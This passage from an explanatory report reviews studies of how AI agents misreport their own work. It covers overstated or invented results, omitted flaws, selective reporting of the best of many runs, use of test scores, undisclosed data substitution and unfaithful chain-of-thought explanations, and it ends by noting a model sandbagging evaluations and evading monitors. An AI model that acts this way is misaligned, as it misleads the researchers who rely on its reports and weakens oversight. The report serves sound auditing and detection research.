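These are older models. The experimenters also created the obstacles, so the results show what agents did when blocked, but not how often agents meet such obstacles in ordinary work.

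### Omission, overstatement and deception

Guo and colleagues call this behaviour deception, but their definition doesn't require intent to deceive. It covers any agent whose report indicates success while the record of its actions indicates failure, including an agent that wrongly believed it had succeeded. The term "overstatement" covers such cases without implying a cause.

An overstatement can be identified by comparing a specific claim with a record that contradicts it or fails to support it. For an omission, the log can show that an action is missing from the report, but someone must still judge whether the reader needed to know about it. The 9% figure from SWE-chat doesn't account for whether the reader needed the missing information, whereas Smyth and colleagues counted omissions of a fact that the user had asked for.

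Showing that an agent deceived someone, in the ordinary sense, requires evidence about the agent as well as the text. The agent must have had the correct information and given a false or incomplete account in order to create a false belief. Some of Guo and colleagues' logs show that the agent had the correct information. One agent recorded that it had found no dose for a drug, then gave the user a specific number. The log doesn't show why. Guo and colleagues suggest that training to produce helpful and complete answers could cause this without any aim to deceive. An experiment could test for such an aim by varying what the agent stood to gain from a false report while keeping its information the same.

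An agent's report can also leave out something the agent recognised as important while working. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models a routine data-processing task in a folder that contained an untrusted file. The file had the same name as a trusted part of Python, so Python could load it by mistake. If Python loaded the file, its code left a harmless marker.

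The untrusted code ran in 62 of 90 trials. In 46 of these 62, the agent wrote something during its work that showed awareness of a risk, but only 13 of the 62 final reports mentioned the issue. So in at least 33 trials, the agent noted a risk and left it out of its report. In three of the 13 reports that mentioned the issue, the agent denied that the code had run, although independent records showed it had run 2, 6 and 19 times.

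The user had asked only for data processing, so an agent might have treated the security problem as outside the task. This would explain the omissions without any intent to mislead, but it wouldn't explain the three false denials. Those agents may have been mistaken about what had happened, but the records don't show whether they were.

All of these comparisons depend on the log, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) makes clear that a log is a sound check on an agent's report only if the agent can't alter it. In the experiment with the untrusted file, the researchers used a monitor outside the agent's environment to record file changes, so they didn't have to rely on the agent's account or the files that remained at the end.

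## What do AI-written accounts of research choices leave out?

When an AI reports only the research attempt that worked, it leaves out information readers need to judge the result. A training method that improves a model's score in a single planned test looks promising, but the same improvement is much weaker evidence if it was the best of 12 attempts. The omission matters little when a coding agent tries 12 fixes for a bug and reports only the one that worked, because a sound fix works however many attempts came before it.

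In the earlier invented example, an agent reported the best of 12 results as if it were the only one. If each test is independent and has a 5% chance of a false positive, a useless method has a 46% chance of at least one apparent success in 12 tests. For *k* tests with a false-positive rate of α, the chance is 1 − (1 − α)ᵏ. At a 5% rate, it passes 50% with the 14th test.

How much this should lower a reader's confidence depends on how often new methods work. Suppose one in ten works, and a single test shows an improvement for 80% of the methods that work and 5% of those that don't. If 1,000 methods were tested once each, 80 working methods and 45 useless ones would show an improvement, so 64% of the improvements would be real. If an agent instead ran 12 independent tests of each method and reported the best, almost all of the 100 working methods would show an improvement, but so would about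 414 of the 900 useless ones. Only about 19% of the improvements would then be real.

A researcher who reads about one test and is 64% confident in the result has reasoned correctly from what the agent reported, and every sentence in the report may be true. If the agent mentioned the other 11 tests, the researcher could apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. The threshold for each test would then be about 0.4%, and the chance of at least one false positive would fall to just under 5%.

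The agent would still have to decide which attempts to count. A run that crashed because of a typo produced no result to choose from, but a run that the agent stopped after seeing a low score did. Both may appear in the log as runs that ended early, so a reader can't tell how many real tests there were, even from a full list of actions.

### Two automated research systems

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested whether automated systems select results in this way. It studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that use language models to take a machine-learning project from idea to finished paper. It looked for four faults: choosing easy benchmarks, letting test data influence training, choosing flattering measures of success, and using test scores to choose which experiment to report.

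The models might have seen the answers to any existing task during training, so the researchers invented a new one. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol", determines whether to accept or reject it. Inventing the task also let the researchers control how hard each dataset was and how many of its answers were wrong.

The test for selective reporting most closely resembles the example of the 12 runs. Machine-learning researchers normally train a method on one set of data, choose among versions using a second (the validation set), and use a third (the test set) only once, at the end. If they choose among versions by test score, that score no longer shows how well the method would do on new data.

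Luo and colleagues took five candidate experiments from each of 20 projects, ranked from best to worst on the training, validation and test sets. They then reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. A system that ignored test scores would have kept choosing the same candidates.

| Candidate chosen (200 trials per column) | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
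|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems used the test scores. The AI Scientist v2 never chose the worst candidate until that candidate was given the best test score, and then chose it about half the time. The researchers had edited the scores by hand, so the experiment shows what the systems select for, but not how much this selection inflates the results in their papers. The inflation would be smaller when the candidates that do best in validation also do best in the test.

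For the benchmark test, the systems had to choose four of 20 datasets. The datasets had random five-letter names, and the researchers shuffled their order for each run. The researchers also listed the best previous score on each dataset, which was higher for easier ones. Agent Laboratory chose the first four datasets on the list in 82.4% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice, regardless of difficulty. The AI Scientist v2 made 47.1% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels. Without the previous scores, that share fell to 18.0%, close to the 20% expected from an even spread.

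Neither system favoured benchmarks on which its own method did well, so this wasn't deliberate cherry-picking. But a benchmark's position in a list is no reason to choose it. Luo and colleagues ended these trials before the systems ran experiments or wrote papers, so the trials don't show what reasons the papers would have given, or whether those would have been the real reasons.

The test of measures had a similar result. The researchers defined two equally reasonable measures of accuracy. One gave more weight to rows with many different shapes, the other to rows with many different colours. They then corrupted the test data so that one measure came out lower. Neither system consistently reported the more flattering measure. When the instructions listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the 10 in which it was lower. When the colour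 measure came first, Agent Laboratory reported both in 17 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither measure in 30% to 60% of runs, depending on the condition, and used others of its own choosing.

### Changes to the data that the papers didn't mention

Luo and colleagues checked whether the systems used test data in training by reversing 20% or 30% of the answers in the test set. A system that had not trained on those answers should then score no higher than about 80% or 70%, respectively, and a much higher score would suggest that it had.

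They found no sign of this in 20 runs of each system. But in four of its runs, The AI Scientist v2 replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it had generated itself, then reported scores between 97% and 100%. Its papers sometimes didn't disclose the replacement. Agent Laboratory used only part of the data in one run and generated its own in another, and disclosed neither change in its papers.

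In the second of those runs, the log contained a reason for the change, that generated data would make training or prototyping faster. That would be sensible in a trial run. But the paper included neither the reason nor the choice, so a reader could not question them.

Both systems are old by the standards of October 2026. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that wrote code for The AI Scientist v2, was no longer available, so Luo and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini instead. Their percentages are therefore poor estimates for current agents, although studies from 2026 have found similar faults in newer ones.

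### What a paper reveals without the log

Luo and colleagues also tested how many of these faults an auditor could detect. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged each project from the paper alone or from the paper, logs and code.

| Fault | Faults caught, paper alone | Faults caught, with logs and code | False alarms, paper alone | False alarms, with logs and code |
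|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmark | 67% | 87% | 52% | 42% |
| Test data used in training | 47% | 83% | 56% | 22% |
| Misuse of measures | 42% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| Selective reporting | 32% | 67% | 25% | 27% |
| All four | 47.0% | 78.3% | 44.3% | 30.0% |

The auditor was right 51.4% of the time (F1 0.48) from the paper alone, which is about chance, and 74.0% of the time (F1 0.75) with the logs and code. Selective reporting was the hardest fault to detect from the paper, probably because the evidence for it is the results that the paper leaves out.

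The papers may reveal more than this comparison suggests. Some faults were too rare in the systems' own work, so the researchers planted them. For example, they altered the code and the logs to make test data leak into training. They don't describe changing the papers to match, so the papers may have contained no clue for the auditor to find.

The logs didn't make the auditor reliable either. If 100 of every 1,000 papers were faulty, an auditor with these error rates would flag about 78 of them, but also 270 of the 900 sound papers. Only 22% of its warnings would be correct, so a person would still have to check them.

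Human experts can do better than this with a paper, at least when the faults are large. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the two reviewers rejected both agents' results. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the central questions of the reviewers' own papers. Those papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. They completed all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions.

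The agents' accounts revealed serious faults to these reviewers, but didn't always explain the agents' choices. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within the first day. If an agent presents the easier remaining aim as its original one, a reader needs an early plan or the log to tell that it abandoned a harder one.

Accounts can leave out whole projects in the same way they leave out single runs. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, describe four attempts to produce a research paper with a chain of six AI agents. Three failed, and the fourth led to a paper that passed human and AI review at an experimental conference for work with AI first authors. Someone who read only the accepted paper would think much better of the system than someone who knew about all four attempts.

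### Newer agents on 100 research tasks

Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, examined more recent agents, including ones that used Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They built 100 tasks from published papers in seven scientific fields. For each task, they told the agent what earlier work had found and what remained unresolved, but not the paper's method or conclusions. Eight combinations of model and agent software attempted every task once, for a total of 800 runs.

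Experts read complete runs and sorted the failures they saw into 45 patterns. Another AI agent then looked for these patterns in all 800 runs, using the logs, code and data as well as the reports. It agreed fairly well with experts on 50 runs that they had also labelled (Cohen's kappa 0.75).

Many of the commonest patterns concern the gap between the work and the written account:

| Pattern | Share of 800 runs |
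|---|---|
| The agent found a serious flaw in its own work and didn't fix it | 82.5% |
| It exaggerated its findings or concealed negative results | 78.1% |
| Its conclusions didn't follow from its results | 77.5% |
| Its code did something different from the method it described | 72.1% |
| It omitted a critical limitation | 62.2% |
| It made claims that no run or log supported | 60.5% |

One of the unsupported claims was an energy figure. An agent had removed half of a small neural network's connections to test whether this would reduce energy use. The agent's report gave the smaller network's energy use as about 596 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), but the results file recorded 1,191.4 picojoules, exactly the same as for the full network. No computation had produced the lower figure. The agent had apparently halved the recorded one, assuming that the hardware would skip the missing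 connections. It mentioned this assumption in brackets, but a reader would still have taken 596 as an experimental result.

Invented results were much rarer, and how often they appeared depended on the model: 3 of 100 runs with Claude Opus 4.8 and 36 of 100 with Qwen3.7-Max. Unsupported claims in general were about equally common in all eight combinations, so a researcher who switches to a stronger model may see fewer invented results without getting much more reliable conclusions.

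Some runs resembled the example of the 12 tests. One agent reported that no model exceeded 85% accuracy at detecting slips in data the agent had generated, and concluded that its hypothesis was false. On an earlier version of the data, with stronger signals, accuracy had reached 100%. Another agent tried a range of cut-off values for its classifiers, sent the results to the scoring service and kept the values that did best on the hidden test data. The log recorded 128 calls to that service. The resulting score means little to a reader who doesn't know about those calls.

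A log can't reveal every omission. Fei and colleagues point out that if an agent never thinks of a second hypothesis, the record contains nothing to compare with the first. An agent could truthfully list everything it tried and still leave out the explanation that a specialist would have tested first.

### Flaws the agent knew about

In the most frequent pattern, the agent found a flaw and didn't fix it, so the important information is often somewhere in what the agent wrote. In one run, an agent compared a simple model for forecasting heating and cooling demand with a neural network and found that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower. But the neural network had barely learned anything. It explained under 8% of the variation in the data, and the agent itself noted that over 60% is typical.

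When reviewing its own work, the agent wrote that the baseline was almost certainly broken and "the headline finding is therefore uninterpretable". But it left the network unchanged and opened the abstract with the 22.4% figure. Someone who read only the abstract would miss the warning.

A list of limitations can also reassure readers without telling them what they need to know. Another agent listed five limitations of a model of how small businesses adopt technology. It left out that its ranking of the obstacles these businesses face followed directly from weights it had chosen, and that it had answered a different question from the one in the task.

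In these cases the agent may have failed to carry a point from one part of its work to another. But *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which a model deliberately changed an experiment, left the change out of its summary and disclosed it only when asked directly.

### Detecting problems in the record

*RIDAR* (Siow, Xin and colleagues, 2026) describes a detection system of the same name that focuses more narrowly on research integrity. One AI agent reads the complete record of a run in segments and proposes possible violations. A second agent, which uses a different model, checks each proposal against the evidence and searches for anything the first one missed. Among other things, they check whether the agent that carried out the run included its doubts and unfavourable results in its final report, and whether it dropped an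 earlier version of an experiment without reporting the results.

Siow and colleagues compared the detector's findings with 17 AI researchers' annotations of 60 runs. About 87% of its findings matched a problem the researchers had marked, and it found about 83% of all the problems they marked (F1 85.2%). They then ran it on 300 runs by six combinations of model and agent software on 50 tasks. It reported 3,964 violations, with at least one in 299 of the 300 runs.

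Two types of violation made up 57.6% of the total. In one, the agent's description of work it had actually done contradicted the record (1,541 findings). In the other, the agent overstated a result or its own contribution, or concealed an important limitation (741 findings).

An example of the first type is a false rationale for a choice. An agent was combining several image-recognition models to identify plant diseases. To see whether its choice of models was stable, it repeated the selection on 40 random resamples of its predictions. One model was selected 38 times, another 25 times and a third 22 times. The agent then added a fourth model without repeating the check. Its report said that the selected core had appeared in more than 90% of the resamples and that this validated the selection, but only one of the four models had appeared that often. Because the agent did run a check, the rationale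 is more convincing than a vague appeal to standard practice, and a reader would need the log to learn that the check didn't support the choice.

The figure of 299 runs out of 300 may overstate how serious the problems were. The detector was instructed not to dismiss minor problems, so a run with one small misstatement counts the same as a run with an invented result. If the detector was as precise here as in the comparison with the researchers, experts wouldn't have marked about 500 of its findings. The open-ended research projects averaged 17.6 findings each, compared with 6.0 and 7.2 for the two groups of tasks with a fixed score, but the open-ended projects required four written reports instead of one, which gave the agents more opportunities to make false claims.

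Some of the conditions also made misconduct easy. To see whether agents would break the rules, the researchers left the test answers where agents could open them and didn't enforce the stated limits on time and computing. The rates of those violations wouldn't apply where the software prevents them. This limitation matters less for misreporting, since an agent can misdescribe its work under almost any conditions.

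The studies by Fei and colleagues and by Siow and colleagues began independently and reached similar conclusions, but both used language models to judge the runs, and some of the agents they tested ran on those same models. Neither study reports how often human researchers' papers would show the same problems under the same scrutiny. Their percentages can't be compared directly with the 37% of coding reports that contained a false or unsupported claim, because the definitions differ.

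Siow and colleagues also tried giving agents feedback from a simpler version of the detector while they worked. The 60 runs with feedback ended with an average of 9.4 violations, compared with 14.9 in matching runs without it. The same model helped give the feedback and count the remaining violations, so some of the improvement may come from agents fixing the violations that model tends to detect.

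### Findings stated too broadly

An account can include every experiment and still mislead by leaving out the conditions under which a result holds. For example, "The method improved accuracy on two of four benchmarks with a small model" easily becomes "the method improves accuracy" in a summary.

*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by 10 language models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models stated findings more broadly than the originals did, even when instructed to be accurate. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did this in 26% to 73% of cases.

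Unlike the studies of research agents, this one included a human comparison. The odds that a summary contained a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high for the language models as for human writers (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70). The models therefore overgeneralised more often than human writers, but less than 4.85 times as often. If human writers did so in 20% of summaries, for example, the models would have done so in about 55%.

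The study tested models from early 2025 or before on summarising other people's research. It therefore can't show how often a current agent overgeneralises about its own work, when it also has the full record of what it did. Fei and colleagues' figure of 78.1% for exaggerated findings or concealed negative results suggests that the problem persists, although it covers more than broad wording.

In one of Siow and colleagues' cases, an agent was careful with its numbers but still overgeneralised. It had developed a faster way for a language model to generate text, and measured how efficiently the method reused stored calculations. It had a valid comparison with only one competing method. It deleted the figure for a second method after recognising that it had never measured it, and wrote that no valid figure existed for a third. It then concluded that its own method was "the most cache-efficient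 among parallel decoders".

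## Are the stated reasons the actual reasons?

A log can show that an agent's claim about an action is false, but it doesn't record the agent's reasons. Researchers can't simply read those reasons from the model's internal calculations. They usually test faithfulness indirectly, by changing something in the model's input, seeing whether the decision changes, and checking whether the explanation mentions what they changed.

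Suppose an agent has to pick one of four benchmarks from a list. A tester shuffles the list several times, and the agent always picks the first one and writes that it is the standard choice. The order influenced the decision, but the explanation left it out. Agent Laboratory's choice of datasets similarly depended on list order, but Luo and colleagues didn't collect its stated reasons.

An explanation that passes such a test may still be unfaithful, because the test covers only the factor that the tester thought to vary.

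### Hints that models used but didn't mention

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) used this method on multiple-choice questions. In one version, the prompt included worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions and wrote explanations justifying that answer without mentioning the pattern.

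*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen et al., 2023) tested whether a model's answer depends on its chain of thought by cutting the text short, or by inserting a mistake and letting the model continue from there. For example, when a 24% in the reasoning for one algebra problem was changed to 20%, the model carried the wrong number through to a different answer. The chain of thought changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems.

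On most tasks, larger models depended less on what they had written. This may be because they could answer more of the questions without working through them. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* later repeated the test on other models and questioned whether it measures faithfulness.

Lanham and colleagues tested whether a chain of thought determines the answer, while Turpin and colleagues tested whether it mentions a hint that steered the model. A chain of thought can determine the answer and still omit the hint, and that omission is the more direct concern for a researcher reading a rationale.

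*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) repeated the hint test on models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. The hints included a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and a block of data that contained the answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

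Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, found similar omissions in somewhat newer models. They gave ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 medical exam questions, each with an added hint that a particular wrong option was correct. The models chose that option 74%, 80% and 85% of the time, respectively. They had answered 86% to 92% of the questions correctly without hints, so most of these choices replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these trials, but the other two models' explanations almost never did.

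These figures may slightly understate how often the models mentioned the hints, because the keyword search used to count mentions could miss indirect references. The person who typed the hint would also already know about it, so leaving it out of the explanation would matter more if someone else were reading. It would also matter more if the influence was something nobody had noticed, such as the order of files in a folder.

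### Is an incomplete explanation unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test confuses incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones. A language model performs so many calculations in parallel that any written explanation must leave most of them out. An explanation could describe real steps in the model's reasoning and still omit the hint.

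Researchers ran the hint test on three small models, and at least 80% of the explanations failed it. In a further test of the failures, they trained the model to forget a single step of its reasoning and checked whether its answer changed. For one model, at least half of the failed explanations they could examine contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten. But when they replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots, the other two models often kept the same answer more than 80% of the time.

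Zaman and Srivastava also had the models write many explanations for each question, and estimated the chance that at least one in 16 would mention the hint. For hints attributed to a professor, it was close to 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. They take the increase over a single attempt as a sign that the explanations were incomplete rather than unfaithful. But the chance of at least one mention rises with the number of attempts for any model that sometimes mentions the hint. If the attempts were independent, a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its explanations would have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.87¹⁶) of mentioning it at least once in 16. A researcher normally reads only one explanation, and would have a 13% chance of seeing the hint mentioned.

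The distinction is useful for understanding models but less useful to the reader. A researcher who reads an incomplete but otherwise faithful rationale still doesn't know about the hint, and may wrongly predict what the agent will do without it.

### Predicting the model's next decision

Tests that rely on misleading a model also become less useful as models get harder to mislead. When Afolabi and colleagues showed models three examples in which the answer was always option B, the models wrongly chose B on only 1% or 2% of the questions that followed. A similar trick had worked well in 2023. If the trick doesn't change the model's answer, there is no hidden influence for the model to disclose in its explanation.

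*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang et al., 2026) avoids this problem by testing whether explanations help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. The test measures this property, called simulatability, by comparing how well the observer predicts with and without the explanation.

In one task, a model reads a description of a patient, decides whether he has heart disease and explains its decision. A second model sees the description and the decision, then reads about a similar patient and predicts what the first model will decide. It makes this prediction once without the explanation and once with it, and the researchers compare both predictions with the first model's actual decision about the similar patient.

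They summarise the results as the normalised simulatability gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09 out of a possible 0.30, so the NSG is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30. This means the explanations removed a net 30% of the predictor's errors. An NSG of 1 would mean perfect predictions, 0 would mean the explanations didn't help, and a negative value would mean they made predictions worse.

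Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Three datasets covered medical conditions, and the other four covered employees leaving their jobs, incomes, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. Except in the moral dilemmas, the cases in each pair came from existing records and differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age and cholesterol level. The researchers used five models as predictors and averaged their results. The table shows five of the 18 models.

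| Model that explained its decisions | Predictors' accuracy without explanations | Predictors' accuracy with explanations | NSG | Pairs on which all five predictors were wrong with the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
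| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Explanations improved predictions for all 18 models, with an NSG of 11.0% to 36.5%. Explanations from the very smallest models helped least, but beyond a modest size there was no clear trend, and Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored highest. Even with explanations, the predictors were wrong on at least 17% of the pairs for every model.

Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations were what Mayne and colleagues call highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors were wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a vehicle would continue straight, killing four men, or swerve, killing four women. It chose to continue, explaining that because the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the two groups, it chose to swerve into the men, though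 anyone who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue straight again.

The explanations may not have caused all of these errors, because the definition doesn't require any of the predictors to have been right without the explanation.

The average also combines very different results across subjects. NSG was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas, where explanations from all four Gemma 3 models made predictions worse. Some research decisions may be more like the moral dilemmas than the diagnoses. Deciding whether a result is strong enough to publish, for example, requires weighing considerations that have no agreed weights.

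All the predictors were models, so the experiment doesn't show how much a person would learn. Two stronger predictors gained about 5 percentage points from explanations, while three weaker ones gained 11 to 12, partly because the stronger ones predicted better without them. A researcher who already knows an agent's habits might likewise gain little. The tasks were also yes-or-no classifications based on a short list of features. A research agent chooses among many options, and its next case may differ from the last in dozens of ways.

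### How much an outsider could have written

Explanations might help prediction without revealing how the model made its decision. Any sensible argument for a diagnosis might help a predictor work out which features usually matter. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each model's explanation with one that a model from a different family had written for the same answer.

| Model family | NSG with the model's own explanations | NSG with other models' explanations |
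|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every model family, models' own explanations were more useful than an outside model's, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of their own decisions that an outside model lacks. Part of the advantage could come from a model rereading its chain of thought, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't write one before answering, also had a small advantage.

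The table also shows that the outsiders' explanations provided 88% to 95% of the gain. Different models may decide such cases for similar reasons, so an outsider's explanation could often be right about the model's reasons. But the predictors did not need the model's own account to learn most of what they learned. A helpful rationale is therefore weak evidence that an agent has described how it reached its decision.

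In *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) show how much a model can write about a decision it had no part in. They collected 100 discussions in which software developers chose how to structure a system and gave their reasons. They showed five language models only the problem and the decision, and asked for the rationale. The developers had posted the discussions after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have memorised them.

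The models gave 63% to 72% of the reasons the developers had given, depending on how the researchers prompted them. Only about 27% of the models' arguments matched one of those reasons. The researchers judged 64% to 69% of the other arguments helpful and 2% to 3% misleading.

Some of the additional arguments may have been among the developers' reasons, since developers usually wrote down fewer than three. The models, which included GPT-3.5, were old even for 2025. They could still produce a sound case for a decision without having seen anyone make it, and a reader couldn't have told from the text which arguments had influenced the developers.

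An agent that explains a choice at the end of a long project could write good arguments for it just by looking at the problem and the choice, whatever its actual reasons were. If the agent chose a benchmark because that benchmark gave the best score, it could still easily justify the choice by citing the benchmark's wide use.

### Do the tests suit written explanations?

In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) doubt that existing tests can establish whether a model's explanation of itself is faithful. Many of these tests remove or change part of the input and treat any change in the answer as the effect of that part. But language models can answer the same question differently on different runs, and removing a comma can change the answer. They may also keep the same answer for other reasons. For example, a model may fall back on general knowledge and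 still classify a review as positive after a tester deletes every word that expresses a feeling.

These objections are strongest against tests that compare two single runs, because a model that switches to the hinted answer might have switched without the hint. They are weaker against Mayne and colleagues' experiment, which used existing records instead of inserting or deleting words. Mayne and colleagues also ran two of the models repeatedly to see how much their inconsistency mattered. A predictor that always knew each model's most likely answer would have had an NSG of 77.8% for one and 91.0% for the other. The actual scores were about 35% for both, so random variation explains only a minority of the errors. The score for one of the two, Qwen 3 32B, stayed between 26% and 30% when the researchers tried three wordings of its instructions on three of the datasets.

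Herrewijnen and colleagues raise another problem that is harder to remove. Asking a model to explain its decision can change the decision, so a test may examine the reasons for a choice the model wouldn't otherwise have made. Mayne and colleagues varied whether the answer or the explanation came first, but always asked for both.

The paper also argues that models have no access to the process that produces their answers. The advantage of models' own explanations over outsiders' is small, but it is evidence against the strongest form of this claim.

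Herrewijnen and colleagues propose also judging explanations by their "actionability", meaning whether they help people make better decisions. A doctor might treat a model's explanation as an argument for a diagnosis and check it against the evidence, without assuming it describes how the model reached the diagnosis. But Herrewijnen and colleagues write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. That claim seems too strong for a doctor who has checked the argument, but right for a researcher who uses the stated reason to decide what to delegate next.

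### Training models to mention what mattered

Developers may also be able to train models to give faithful explanations. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) rewarded models for mentioning a factor only when it had changed their decision. This differs from training models to admit faults in their work, because a model can have a hidden reason for a good decision.

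In one example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report. Asked why, a model might answer that Jordan wanted to help. Inserting the word "secretly" might change the model's answer to say that Jordan wanted to take the credit. A faithful explanation of the new answer would mention the secrecy. If the answer had stayed the same, a faithful explanation wouldn't cite the inserted word as a reason.

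During training, the model received a reward of 1 when its explanation mentioned an influential factor or left out one that had no influence, and 0 otherwise. Half the training examples contained an influential factor, so the model couldn't do well by always mentioning the inserted words or by never mentioning them. The researchers measured the correlation between whether a factor had influenced the decision and whether the explanation mentioned it. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match.

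For randomly inserted words, the scores rose to 0.536 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.404 for Qwen3 8B. If explanations mentioned the factor half the time, a score of 0.536 would mean they correctly mentioned it or left it out in about 77% of cases. For hints about what a user or teacher believed, the paper reports 0.664 and 0.607. It also reports exactly these scores for a different training method, where they measured something else, so they may be a mistake in one of the two places.

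One method trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether a factor had changed their decision. The models got much better at this, but they often still wrote in their explanations that the factor had made no difference. A model can therefore detect an influence when asked about it directly and still leave it out of its written explanation.

The trained behaviour carried over well to new sets of questions but poorly to new kinds of influence. Llama trained on random words scored only 0.178 on hints about users' beliefs, and Qwen transferred even less. This is a serious limitation because researchers can't list in advance everything that might influence an agent's choice of method.

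The gains may also be smaller than they look. Before training, Cheah and colleagues recorded which factors changed each model's decisions, but they didn't update these records as the model changed. Part of the improvement could have come from decisions shifting to fit the old records. They also didn't measure whether training made the models' answers less accurate. Both models were small, and their explanations became shorter, which could leave readers with less context.

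### The chain of thought as evidence

A model's chain of thought is more likely to contain its real reasons than a rationale written afterwards, because the model writes it before the decision. However, Lanham and colleagues found that models sometimes reach the same answer without a chain of thought.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) argues that people should treat the chain of thought as a scratchpad rather than the model's account of itself. A scratchpad may be incomplete or even contain false statements and still show what someone was working on. The chain of thought should be most informative when the model can't do the task without it.

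To test this, METR gave models math problems that they couldn't solve on their own, along with a clue to the answer. A right answer showed that the model had used the clue. Some of the 131 clues stated the answer outright, while others took several steps to work out. In one, two colleagues discussed a brainteaser by email, and the answer to the math problem was the brainteaser's solution plus 4.

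Among 21,272 runs in which the models needed the chain of thought to understand the clue, METR found only three in which a model might have neither shown the steps nor mentioned the clue. The models did much worse by the stricter standard of earlier studies, which required them to acknowledge using a clue. One of METR's invented examples shows the difference. A model writes that it saw some numbers in a dream, then does exactly the arithmetic that the clue suggests. Its account of where the numbers came from is false, but a reader can see that it isn't solving the original problem.

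METR also had another model read each chain of thought without being told whether the run had included a clue. It correctly identified 99.3% of the runs with a clue and 96.2% of those without. To get enough cases, METR had used an unusual prompt that made the models rely on the clues, and this prompt might also have made them mention the clues more often. METR also tried prompts designed to make the models hide their reasoning, and the results held up against modest attempts of this kind.

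METR's argument suggests that a researcher is more likely to find a hidden reason in an agent's chain of thought if acting on that reason took several steps of thinking. An agent can pick the first benchmark in a folder without working anything out, so its reason may leave no trace. Comparing 12 results to find the best takes several steps, and the agent is more likely to write some of them down.

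Researchers may not be able to see the chain of thought, or have time to read it. It also isn't always more useful for predicting decisions than an explanation written for the user. In Mayne and colleagues' tests of Qwen 3 models, these explanations had a higher NSG than the chain of thought. The chains of thought averaged 722 words and the explanations 135, so the predictors may have had trouble finding the important parts in the chains of thought.

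The chain of thought may also be becoming less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reports that the model's "monitorability", or how well someone reading its chain of thought can detect misbehaviour, is lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Stack, the accompanying model card calls the decrease "substantial".

OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought and less likely to reveal incriminating information there. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected by the monitors. It could also sometimes evade them while carrying out sabotage that the testers had requested.

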